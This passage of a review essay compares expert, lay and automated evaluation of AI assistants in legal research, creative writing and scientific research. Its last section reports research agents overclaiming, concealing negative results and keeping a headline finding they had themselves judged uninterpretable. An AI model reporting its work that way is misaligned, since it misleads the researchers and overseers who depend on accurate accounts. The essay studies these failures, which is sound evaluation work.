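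Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on slightly more than one question in six, but it gave incomplete answers to 62%, so more than two in five of its complete answers were hallucinations. The graders could see why the tools failed because the tools listed the documents they had retrieved. Errors of reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when it had found the right documents. Poor retrieval was the most common cause for Lexis+ AI, contributing to 47% of its hallucinations. A developer would fix these problems in different ways but could not tell them apart from an error rate alone.

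In several answers, Westlaw's tool repeated a statement from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool omits citations to cases that Westlaw's own warning system has flagged, but keeps the statements taken from them. If so, the safeguard was making the error harder for lawyers to find.

### The dispute over the products

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's main research tool, because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports Thomson Reuters' objection that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into cases and statutes. A critic named Lambert made the same complaint. The researchers then added the Westlaw tool, according to LawNext's *In Redo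 of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). The objection was reasonable, but the Westlaw tool performed worse than Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of question its customers ask. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), it added that inaccuracies often appear next to the right answer. This is a fair criticism of the scoring, which counts a whole answer as a hallucination if it contains one false statement. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw's had more room for error. Magesh and colleagues also chose difficult questions on purpose and do not present their figures as the error rate in everyday use. Their study refutes the claim that RAG had eliminated hallucinations, but lawyers can't use it to estimate how often they will encounter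 one.

### Systems in 2026

Both companies have since released new products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the old results to these products. It also describes United States v. Farris, an April 2026 case in which a lawyer used CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer tool. The authorities cited in the lawyer's briefs were real, but the court found false quotations and misleading arguments.

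Test results have improved, but the size of the improvement depends on the scoring. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the best accuracy on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, was 89% in October 2026, up from about 64% in early 2023. On Legal Research Bench, the share of answers that met every criterion rose from 48% to 55% between July and October 2026. On LegalReasonBench, no model has met every criterion on any matter. These results are compatible because a model that meets each criterion 83% of the time would meet all of ten independent criteria only about 16% of the time. Meeting every criterion is the more relevant measure for a court filing, where one false citation can lead to sanctions.

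*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analyzed eight research systems that answered questions about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a national civil code in French. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8% to 48%. The best system, built on GPT-5, had 8% on the civil code and 20% on the GDPR. The 8% may be too low, because the same system has 16.6% on a stricter count that is supposed to include only contradicted claims, and that count cannot exceed the broader one.

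Chatbots without a legal database still invent cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting requests modeled on real filings to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. The share of citations with a nonexistent case or mismatched name fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

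### What automated checkers catch

Two studies planted errors in real legal documents to test whether models could find them. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) replaced the cited case or changed only the page number, then gave 14 model configurations the passage and the cited text. Liu and colleagues gave their models search tools and access to a legal database. Their best checker, built on GPT-5, reliably found missing cases and mismatched names.

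| Planted error | Verma, court opinions | Verma, briefs | Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case | 95–100% caught | 93–100% | – |
| Another case from the same document | 74–93% | – | – |
| Wrong page of the right case | 37–61% | 52–83% | 52.8% |
| Altered quotation | – | – | 95.2% |
| Misstated content | – | – | 83.2% |

Verma found that the models often accepted a wrong page because it dealt with the same topic. A wrong page number is less serious than a false claim, since the case may support the claim on another page. But a checker that made the same mistake would also accept Westlaw's account of Robers. A checker can also fail when a page number is missing from a free database, as happened in some of Liu and colleagues' tests.

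False alarms also limit these checkers. Suppose a brief has 40 citations, two of them to the wrong page. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would catch about one of the two and wrongly flag about five correct citations, at the rates Verma measured on court opinions. Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 checker caught 84.4% of planted errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was 55%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Half of the test excerpts contained a planted error, so a larger share of warnings would be false in documents with fewer errors.

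Models also struggle when the right authority is absent. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked models which holding (decision on a legal point) a court had cited a case for, with "none of these" among the options. The correct holding was missing from 1,670 items. Six inexpensive generative models, most of them on their lowest reasoning setting, still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these items. Stronger models might do better, but a checker that picks the nearest match instead of "none of these" is unlikely to notice an omission.

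### Whether an authority licenses a claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a test that covers more of what lawyers look for. They write it as a relation $W(c, a, k)$ between a claim $c$, an authority $a$ and a legal context $k$, which includes the place, the date and the stage of the case. The authority warrants the claim if it meets five conditions:

1. It exists.
2. It supports the claim.
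3. It applies in this context.
4. It is current on the relevant date.
5. It has the legal status that the answer gives it, so that a dissenting opinion, for example, does not pass for binding law.

In the main example, a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks, "Do I have 30 days to appeal?" An assistant says yes and cites a real federal rule that gives 30 days, but the next part of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Checking that the cited rule exists and is on topic would miss the error, because the 30-day limit doesn't apply to this case. The error can harm the user even though the stated deadline is too early, because someone who gets this answer on day 40 may abandon an appeal they could still file.

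The proposal also grades what the assistant does when it lacks a sufficient warrant. It may need to narrow its answer, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a mistaken premise or decline to answer. A blanket refusal scores poorly because it withholds information that the law supports. An answer that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit on this part.

So far, Taranukhin and Shwartz have tried their labels only on 18 answers to six questions, all of which they wrote themselves. This test shows that the labels can separate a relevant citation from a warranted claim, but it doesn't measure how often real assistants fail. The method also takes a lot of expert work, because it organizes lawyers' judgment rather than replacing it. A legally trained reviewer has to audit which statements matter, and experts have to confirm a model's verdict on high-risk claims.

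### People without lawyers

Most of these tests begin with a question that a lawyer has already organized. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), Lou and Shin argue that such tests leave out much of a lawyer's work, which is to find the relevant facts in a client's story and identify the legal problem. In about three quarters of civil cases in US state courts, at least one party has no lawyer to do this work.

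Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord kicked me out, can I sue?" The landlord may have sent a notice, changed the locks or won an eviction order in court, and the tenant's rights differ in each case. The tenant may not know that the difference matters, or may not realize that an envelope they received contains a court summons. A lawyer who writes a test question about an illegal lockout has already specified what the landlord did, so the test cannot catch an assistant that would guess instead of asking.

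Mistaken beliefs about the law create a different problem. The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested did best on questions with a false premise, perhaps because some of the premises were so strange. One question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on false-premise questions, although their main set contained only 13 of them. The veteran's mistaken belief about the 30-day deadline is more dangerous than the one about sunlight, because a 30-day deadline does apply in most civil appeals.

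There is good evidence that people without lawyers describe their cases differently than lawyers would. In an experiment that Lou and Shin cite, laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock court website. The laypeople reported legally relevant details less effectively. Retired judges who did not know who had written each claim also rated the laypeople's claims lower overall, though some laypeople did well and some lawyers did badly. In a survey of federal courts, judges and clerks complained that people without lawyers left out facts or told long stories in which important facts were hard to find.

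The evidence on how assistants respond to such descriptions is much weaker. Lou and Shin added typos and irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 law exam questions, and the accuracy of three small, older models generally fell. They did not test the more serious problems, missing facts and mistaken beliefs. Das and colleagues report fewer hallucinations on questions written for a legal expert persona than on those written for a citizen or civil officer, but the questions also differed in content, and no actual citizens took part.

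Studies with actual litigants or legal-aid clients are hard to find. Williams found no research on whether people who represent themselves can judge AI-generated legal writing. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in public defense, but not their clients. The interviewees insisted on human verification. Court records are the closest substitute for studies with litigants. Cheong and colleagues cite a tracker that by April 2026 had recorded fabricated citations by 803 self-represented litigants, 509 attorneys and 16 judges. These figures cannot show which group makes more errors per filing. They also include only mistakes that a court noticed, so they omit anyone who missed a deadline on a chatbot's advice and never filed anything.

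The veteran's question is an example of how litigants can help elicit errors and lawyers can help recognize them. The litigant's mistaken belief makes the assistant more likely to give the wrong answer, and also makes that answer look right to the litigant. A lawyer would recognize the error but might never trigger it, because a lawyer would probably ask how long the deadline is when a federal agency is a party, which points the assistant to the right rule. Lawyers also elicit errors, for instance by asking about a point on which federal courts disagree.

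### Could lawyers script the clients and programs check the citations?

A lawyer who has advised hundreds of tenants knows many of their misunderstandings and can write them into simulated clients. A program can then vary the state, the date and the fact the client leaves out across thousands of conversations, without putting a real tenant's home at risk. Simulation also avoids exposing confidential cases, a major concern for the public defenders Cheong and colleagues interviewed.

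Automated checks could prevent much of the harm that courts now see. Demir cites a tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, a filing cited a real authority for something it does not support. The other 1,270 presumably involve errors such as invented cases and false quotations, most of which a program could catch. Checks can also reduce miscitations of real authorities, which are harder to detect. Demir accepted the best generative model's answer only if a second, cheaper type of model agreed, and disputed answers went to a person. This halved the model's wrong citations. Lawyers also miss citation errors. Liu and colleagues' checker found several in briefs that lawyers had filed with state supreme courts before language models were in use.

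This is a strong case for running automated checks on every citation and for using lawyer-written clients before real ones, but a weaker case for relying on these alone. Half of the wrong citations remained in Demir's experiment, and a citation check doesn't help a tenant whose assistant never asked about the court summons. Lawyers also mostly meet people who sought a lawyer's help, and people who ask a chatbot instead may misunderstand different things. No published study seems to have compared lawyer-written clients with real ones on the same assistant, as the Oxford trial did with patients.

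## Writing assistants: how expert, lay and automated judgements differ

A lawyer who says that a case does not support a claim can point to the page that proves it, but two careful readers can disagree about whether a story's ending is moving or sentimental without either being mistaken. Laban and colleagues left creative tasks out of their experiment with split instructions. A tester who includes them has no answer key and must ask someone whether the writing is good, and the answer depends heavily on who is asked.

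### Fourteen questions about a short story

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) tests stories against criteria proposed by eight writers and writing teachers, which the team condensed into 14 yes-or-no questions. Ten other experts, including professors, literary agents and writers with a master of fine arts (MFA), answered the questions for 48 stories without knowing where each came from. Twelve stories were from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the rest from one-sentence summaries of those stories' plots. The table shows how often the experts answered yes.

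| Question | *New Yorker* | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it free of clichés? | 91.7% | 2.8% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| Does it have subtext (meaning below the surface)? | 88.9% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Does it give convincing voices to different characters? | 72.2% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 19.4% |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 91.7% | 8.3% | 19.4% | 33.3% |
| Average of all 14 | 84.7% | 8.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% |

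The experts also explained their answers. One objected to a GPT-3.5 story in which reality hits a woman like a tidal wave and she then uses her experience to "heal wounds". Others complained of overwrought metaphors, moralizing conclusions and implausible happy endings.

The experts' verdicts reflected more than personal taste. Their agreement on single questions averaged 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more about subtext (0.66) than about whether the story was coherent (0.27). Three language models' answers to the same questions barely correlated with the experts'. All these models are now old, and the human stories came from one of the most selective magazines in the world, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current assistants.

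### The same excerpts, judged by writers and by other readers

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programs to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers: twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content.

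The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, without labels, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. The writers never judged their own work.

A second round used fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected text. The team bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's works. Each copy learned to turn a plain description of a passage into the passage. The training data excluded the passages that the writers had imitated. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt.

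| | Writers, quality | Writers, style | Other readers, quality | Other readers, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
| After fine-tuning | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

The figures for ordinary prompting follow from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report, which look more dramatic. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $p$, the reported ratio is

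$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The writers' ratio for quality under ordinary prompting is 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. But this ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI excerpt, so the writers chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time, or a little less than three times as often as the AI one.

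Under ordinary prompting, the writers and the Prolific readers disagreed about which excerpts were better written. A developer who had asked only the Prolific readers would have concluded that the models already wrote slightly better than trained writers, and would not have learned what the writers disliked. After fine-tuning, the writers preferred the models' excerpts. Their original judgement therefore applied only to those models with those instructions, and a developer who changes the system needs a new expert study.

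The second round used fewer authors and only one of the three models, so its pairs differed slightly from those in the first. But a different mix of authors can't explain the reversal, because the share of choices for the AI excerpt rose for 29 of the 30 authors on style and for 24 on quality.

Among other things, fine-tuning reduced habits that the writers had learned to dislike. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the excerpts from ordinary prompting but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. In the first round, the higher an excerpt's AI score from Pangram, the less the writers liked it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer made a measurable contribution.

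### What the two groups were looking for

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same contest with 131 lay judges and adds the judges' reasons. The 28 writers are the same, and apparently so are their judgements, so the paper is not independent confirmation. Its numbers differ because it counts the majority verdict of three experts on each pair. Counted this way, experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs under ordinary prompting and the AI text in 62.2% after fine-tuning. Because majority verdicts leave out dissenting votes, the 82.7% makes the preference for human text look stronger than it was among individual choices, where it was 73%.

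The lay majority chose the AI text for quality in 56.0% of pairs in the first round and 68.9% after fine-tuning. The first-round results are weak support for the claim in the paper's abstract that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing, because 56% of 150 pairs could easily be chance and the same judges slightly favored the human text on style. The larger Prolific sample is better evidence that general readers had a real but modest preference for the AI's prose.

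Lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace was famous for long sentences. The experts wrote longer explanations and more often pointed to particular lines. Two of them separately faulted the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much.

The experts also agreed with one another far more than the lay readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the writers' agreement on quality at 0.41 under ordinary prompting and 0.67 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the Prolific readers. A developer would therefore learn almost nothing about lay readers in general from a handful of lay testers, but can get a fairly stable answer from three trained writers.

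People who judge writing consistently can still be relying on shortcuts. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told 21 of the writers which excerpts were AI-generated, one said they had been looking "primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier excerpt over the more original one. Some lost confidence in their ability to judge writing.

The excerpts were also too short to reveal weak plots or characters who never develop. *StoryScope* (2026), which compares human and AI fiction, finds that narrative choices distinguish AI stories from human ones even without the surface style. Fine-tuning on short passages might remove the clichés without changing these choices, so the writers might be less impressed by a whole story.

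Outside an experiment, readers may know that a text is AI-generated. In *Know Your Author* (2026), labeling short fiction as human or AI made no reliable difference to readers' ratings. This is some evidence that results from blind studies also apply to labeled text, although the study may have missed a small difference.

### Why earlier studies disagree

Earlier studies seemed to contradict each other. In one, ordinary readers preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of poets such as Shakespeare. In another, critics consistently ranked the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue in *The Reader is the Metric* that such studies disagree because their readers value different things.

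They combined five datasets with 1,471 texts and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. Their starting point is that reader $j$ gives text $i$ a value

$$U_j(x_i) = \sum_f w_{jf}\,x_{if}$$

where $x_{if}$ is the amount of feature $f$ in the text and $w_{jf}$ is how much the reader cares about it. In practice they trained a more flexible model for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader had rated higher, then recorded how much the model relied on each feature.

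The method sorted the readers into two groups without any information about their expertise. One group, mostly lay readers, responded to sentence complexity, rich vocabulary and readability. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to variety of themes, rhythm, rhetorical devices and shifts in emotion. Literature students were split between the two.

The datasets also differ greatly in how often readers preferred an AI text to a human one:

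| Readers | Human writers | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | 57.6% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 23.0% |
| Critics | Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| Critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | 2.2% |

As the readers become more expert, however, the human writers competing with the AI also become stronger, so we can't tell from these percentages how much of the difference comes from each. The division of readers into two groups may also be partly an artifact, since each person judged texts from only one dataset. The contest with the MFA writers avoids both problems because experts and general readers judged the same pairs. Their disagreement supports Marco and colleagues' explanation, even if it does not account for the whole range from 2% to 58%.

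Some literary scholars think lay preferences are the wrong measure. Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, point out that about 90% of participants in the poetry study seldom read poetry. They argue that such readers reward a text for being easy and miss the depth that makes literature last. They propose a questionnaire modeled on how publishers decide whether to accept a story.

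Critics are suited to judging an assistant that is supposed to help people write literature, but if it helps someone write a wedding speech, the guests are better judges. Sometimes the user is the only reader. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examines more than 500,000 ChatGPT conversations and finds that over a third involve some kind of fiction, much of it requested by a small number of heavy users. Some of them ask for variations on the same story over long periods. A critic would call the results repetitive, but these users may want repetition.

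### Can a model stand in for the reader?

Many developers use another model to grade creative writing. *LLM Review* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o to score science fiction, on the grounds that language models match human evaluators even on creativity.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption with a different judge. They collected 441 ratings from 115 people for 200 short stories. Half the stories came from a Reddit writing forum and half from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 3.3, an open model, rated the same stories on the same five-point scales. Neither the people nor Llama was told who or what had written each story.

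People rated the human and AI stories about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 and 3.27. Llama's scores averaged 4.90 for the human stories, and it gave every AI story a perfect 5, so a developer could not use them to find out which of the five models writes best. Its scores for the human stories varied a little more, but their rank correlation with people's scores was only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

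Text statistics did no better. The Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text's wording already appears on the web, correlated at 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity.

As in Dou and colleagues' comparison, the low correlations partly reflect noise in the human ratings, since each story had only about two raters. Most participants were native Italian speakers, and many of them probably read the human stories in a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have made the authors' voices less distinctive. Neither the noise nor the translation explains the hundred perfect scores.

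Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama had not written any of the stories, so it seems to favour the style of AI text in general. Llama 3.3 is also much older than the models it judged. A stronger judge might do better, but a developer would first have to check its judgements against those of the intended readers.

### One writing task with simulated and real participants

A writing assistant also has to work with users who edit its text. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran nearly the same editing experiment with simulated and real users.

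Gröner and Chiou tested whether a writing assistant can learn from a user's edits. The assistant summarizes a short Wikipedia article, the user edits the summary to suit an audience, such as children watching television or busy managers, and the assistant moves on to the next article. One version of the assistant learns nothing from the edits. A second sees the user's last five edits as examples. A third keeps a written list of the user's apparent preferences and updates it after each edit. If learning works, users should have less to change over time, so Gröner and Chiou measured how similar each summary was to its edited version.

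In the simulation, GPT-4o played both the assistant and the user. After a single edit, both learning versions did better than the version that learned nothing, but they did not improve further over the remaining articles. A developer would conclude from this that learning from edits works almost immediately.

The experiment with people led to the opposite conclusion. Neither the version without learning nor the one with examples improved significantly between the first summary and the tenth. The version with a preference list did, but only eight people used it, and they seemed to be only deleting sentences. Gröner and Chiou concluded that learning from edits brought no benefit worth the extra computation.

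Some findings did carry over from the simulation to real people. In both experiments, the assistant's default style suited managers better than children. People rated the managers' summaries about 22 points higher than the children's on a 100-point scale, and in the simulation the version that learned nothing did about as well for managers as the other two. The simulation also showed that any gains came early, so the researchers could halve the number of articles for the human participants.

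The main conclusion failed to carry over at least partly because GPT-4o edits differently from people. Its revisions were more extreme and more consistent, which made its preferences easy to learn. Its edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people's. It even changed summaries that were already suitable, until the researchers added a step to check first whether any change was needed. People often made only the smallest change needed. The assistant in the simulation probably also had an advantage because it was learning the preferences of a copy of itself.

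The human results are not a reliable standard either. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, though some of those 16 may have liked it as it was. Looser exclusion rules did not change the conclusions much, but with groups of 8 to 13 people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The study is better evidence that the simulation exaggerated the benefit than that there was no benefit.

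### Which failures each method finds

| Method | Failures it finds well | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Broken constraints, repeated words and sentence patterns | A story much shorter than the user asked for |
| Trained writers | Clichés, weak subtext, loss of voice | Characters reduced to stereotypes of their religion |
| Real users | A tool that does not fit how they work | Long waits, or edits that the assistant ignores |

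Programs are good at finding failures that can be counted. The models in Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison with *The New Yorker* typically wrote stories 20% to 50% shorter than requested, and the researchers had to ask for expansions up to 20 times. A word counter can find this failure automatically in every story. According to *StoryScope*, even simple classifiers reliably detect surface habits of AI text, such as too many em dashes or the word "delve".

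A program can detect repetition but can't determine whether it is a fault. In Tutone and colleagues' data, people gave somewhat higher marks for richness of detail to stories with more repetitive sentence structures. A trained writer can tell a deliberate refrain from a habit, and can also notice what is missing, such as subtext in the dialogue.

But a writer who sees only finished texts will miss failures that emerge while someone uses the tool. Gröner and Chiou's assistant with the preference list took longer to load, and a disproportionate number of the people they excluded had been using it. They suspect that the delays tired people out, which did not happen with the simulated user. The assistant also correctly recorded that a user had shortened a summary significantly, but it did not record the lengths before and after, and its later summaries were no shorter. An expert might approve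 of each summary even though the user has to keep shortening them.

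## Scientific assistants: what specialists find in plausible work

A program can check more of a scientific paper than of a short story. It can rerun a calculation or search for a quotation in the cited article. But a paper can pass these checks and still claim more than its data support or treat a minor point as the main one, and a reader from another field may not notice. Researchers have tested assistants on reviewing the literature and carrying out a study, two tasks that contain both kinds of problem.

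### One weather pattern, 102 articles

A tester has to know everything that belongs in a literature review to find out what an AI-written one leaves out. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used a subject small enough for this, the Spanish plume, which is a weather pattern associated with severe thunderstorms in western Europe. In 2025, Schultz and two other meteorologists published a review of all 102 articles they could find that used the phrase "Spanish plume". Only 18 of them discussed the plume in any depth, and the rest mentioned it in passing.

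The test had four steps: finding the articles, interpreting each one, writing a synthesis and proposing future research. Five AI tools searched for the articles. OpenAI's Codex found the most, 42, and all five together found 57. Restricted access caused most of the shortfall. After the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex found 82 articles, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79, up from 15. Library access therefore fixes much of the problem, but without it, a user who doesn't know the literature can't tell from the list that half the articles are missing.

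In the second step, Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM received all 102 articles and filled in a table with one row for each. A script that checked their quotations found that Codex and Claude Code quoted accurately every time, while NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations. All three recognized the 18 substantial articles, but they also classed many of the passing mentions as substantial: 40% for Claude Code, 77% for NotebookLM and 79% for Codex. Codex's table therefore listed 84 articles as discussing the plume in depth, when only 18 did.

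Each tool then wrote a synthesis organized around ten themes. Two specialists scored the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. One was Schultz, and the other was Alexandra Anderson-Frey, an expert on severe storms who had not worked on the 2025 review. Both rated all three syntheses higher for accuracy than for insight. Anderson-Frey's averages were 3.6 to 3.8 for accuracy and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight.

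The specialists also found errors that checking quotations would not reveal. One synthesis claimed that a warm conveyor belt, which is a current of warm air, brought cooler air. Another claimed "absolute consensus" in the literature, although the instructions forbade claims of consensus that the articles did not demonstrate. A less obvious error was describing the plume as a warm, moist layer. The 1968 article that first described the mechanism defines the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several later articles get this wrong, so the tool had copied a mistake from the literature, and a reader who checked those articles would find support for it.

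The claim by Al Kalbani and colleagues that only an expert would have caught this error is slightly too strong. Claude Code's list of gaps in the research included the fact that some articles call the dry air aloft the plume and others the moist air beneath it. But the prompt had asked about differences in how articles use the term, and the people who wrote the prompt already knew about the confusion. A specialist also knows that the 1968 definition has priority, and so can tell that the conflict is an error and not just a difference in usage.

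The scores are a weak basis for choosing a tool because the two specialists gave the same score only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently, and each tool ran only once. The prompt may also partly explain the low marks for insight, since it penalized unsupported statements and included no request for interpretation. The tools did better in the last step, where Codex and Claude Code proposed research topics close to those in the published review, including the study of plumes that produce no storms.

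### Two research questions that the reviewers had already answered

Carrying out a study leaves more room for bad judgment than summarizing other people's studies. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answer. They then asked the researchers who had written the paper, and had spent months on the same question, to review what the agents produced.

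One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy because new data differ from the old. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credit for computing.

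The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa reviewed the paper on personality traits, and Viet Nguyen reviewed the one on the alarm.

Each agent also had its paper reviewed by a second AI agent, which saw only the finished document and a conference review form. Kirgis and colleagues matched the experts' core criticisms with passages from the last of these self-reviews:

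| Paper | Expert's criticism | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | Unclear purpose, since changing weights works no better than an existing method | Claims only to measure traits, with no clear claim to control them |
| Traits | Traits seem hand-picked | Traits are the "friendliest possible case" |
| Traits | Measure may be circular | Word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
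| Traits | Little justification for the small training data | Training on harmless tone makes the lack of harmful actions almost true by definition |
| Traits | Dense, heavily hedged writing | A long hedged passage argues with imaginary reviewers |
| Alarm | A few failed signals do not prove that none can work | Six failed statistics do not establish this |
| Alarm | Repeats the work of two earlier papers | Off-the-shelf method that largely confirms what people expected |
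| Alarm | Irrelevant engineering detail and too little validation | Relies on the agent's own, weaker versions of rival methods |

The self-reviews thus touched on every core criticism, though some of the matches are loose. Nguyen named the two papers whose work the agent had repeated, whereas the self-review said only that the method was off the shelf. The passage matched to the complaint about engineering detail is about validation, not the writing. The experts' full reviews also contain finer points that the comparison leaves out. Nguyen noticed that the main text and the appendix describe two different tests, and Africa wanted a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions. The self-reviews may have raised these points elsewhere.

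The main weakness of the self-reviews was that they listed the most damaging flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. Across fifteen rounds of revision, no self-review recommended acceptance, but most rated the paper a "Weak Reject", which suggests that it needs only modest improvement. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An expert who considered the paper in the alarm study beyond repair would have told the agent to start again. The agent had given up on all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, though 110 hours remained.

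Nguyen's review also draws on knowledge that may be unpublished. He wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried do not work. The agent's negative results were therefore probably right, and its mistake was to conclude from them that no signal could work.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, since the agents' own reviewers rejected the papers too. A repeat of the alarm study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, although stronger models have appeared since. A larger limitation is that neither paper was good, so the results don't show whether the AI reviewers can recognize poor research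 or reject everything.

### Failures that the agents' own files reveal

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, collected failures on a much larger scale. They turned published papers and existing benchmark problems from seven scientific fields into 100 research tasks and gave each task to eight AI systems. Experts read complete runs, including the code, data and logs, and sorted the failures they found into 45 types with four underlying causes.

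| Cause | Share of all failures | Frequent type | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the work does not support | 31.0% | Conclusion does not follow from the method | 77.5% |
| Shallow reasoning and failure to change course | 27.6% | Agent finds a critical flaw and leaves it uncorrected | 82.5% |
| Shortcuts and misleading reporting | 33.5% | Overclaiming and concealing negative results | 78.1% |
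| Engineering faults | 7.9% | Crashes and numerical errors | – |

In one run, the agent compared ways to forecast how much heating and cooling a building needs. It reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But the network had learned so little that it was barely better than predicting the average every time. The agent recognized this in its own review and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It still left the 22.4% at the start of the abstract instead of retraining the network, which would have taken little effort.

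Experts could not read all 800 runs this closely, so Fei and colleagues built an automated judge that can open the files and run the code. They compared it with experts on 50 runs using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. The judge and the experts agreed on 92.1% of decisions about whether a run contained a given type of failure, but chance alone would produce agreement about two thirds of the time because most types are absent from most runs. Kappa was 0.75 for the 45 types and 0.83 for the four causes. The experts reached 0.85 among themselves after five rounds of refining the categories. The judge missed about one in five of the failures that the experts had marked, and about one in seven of its findings were wrong.

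A model that saw only the transcript, not the files, did much worse, with a kappa of 0.53 for the types. Many of these failures are therefore hard to see for reasons unrelated to scientific expertise. For example, to notice that a report describes a procedure the code never carries out, a checker needs access to the code more than advanced training in the field.

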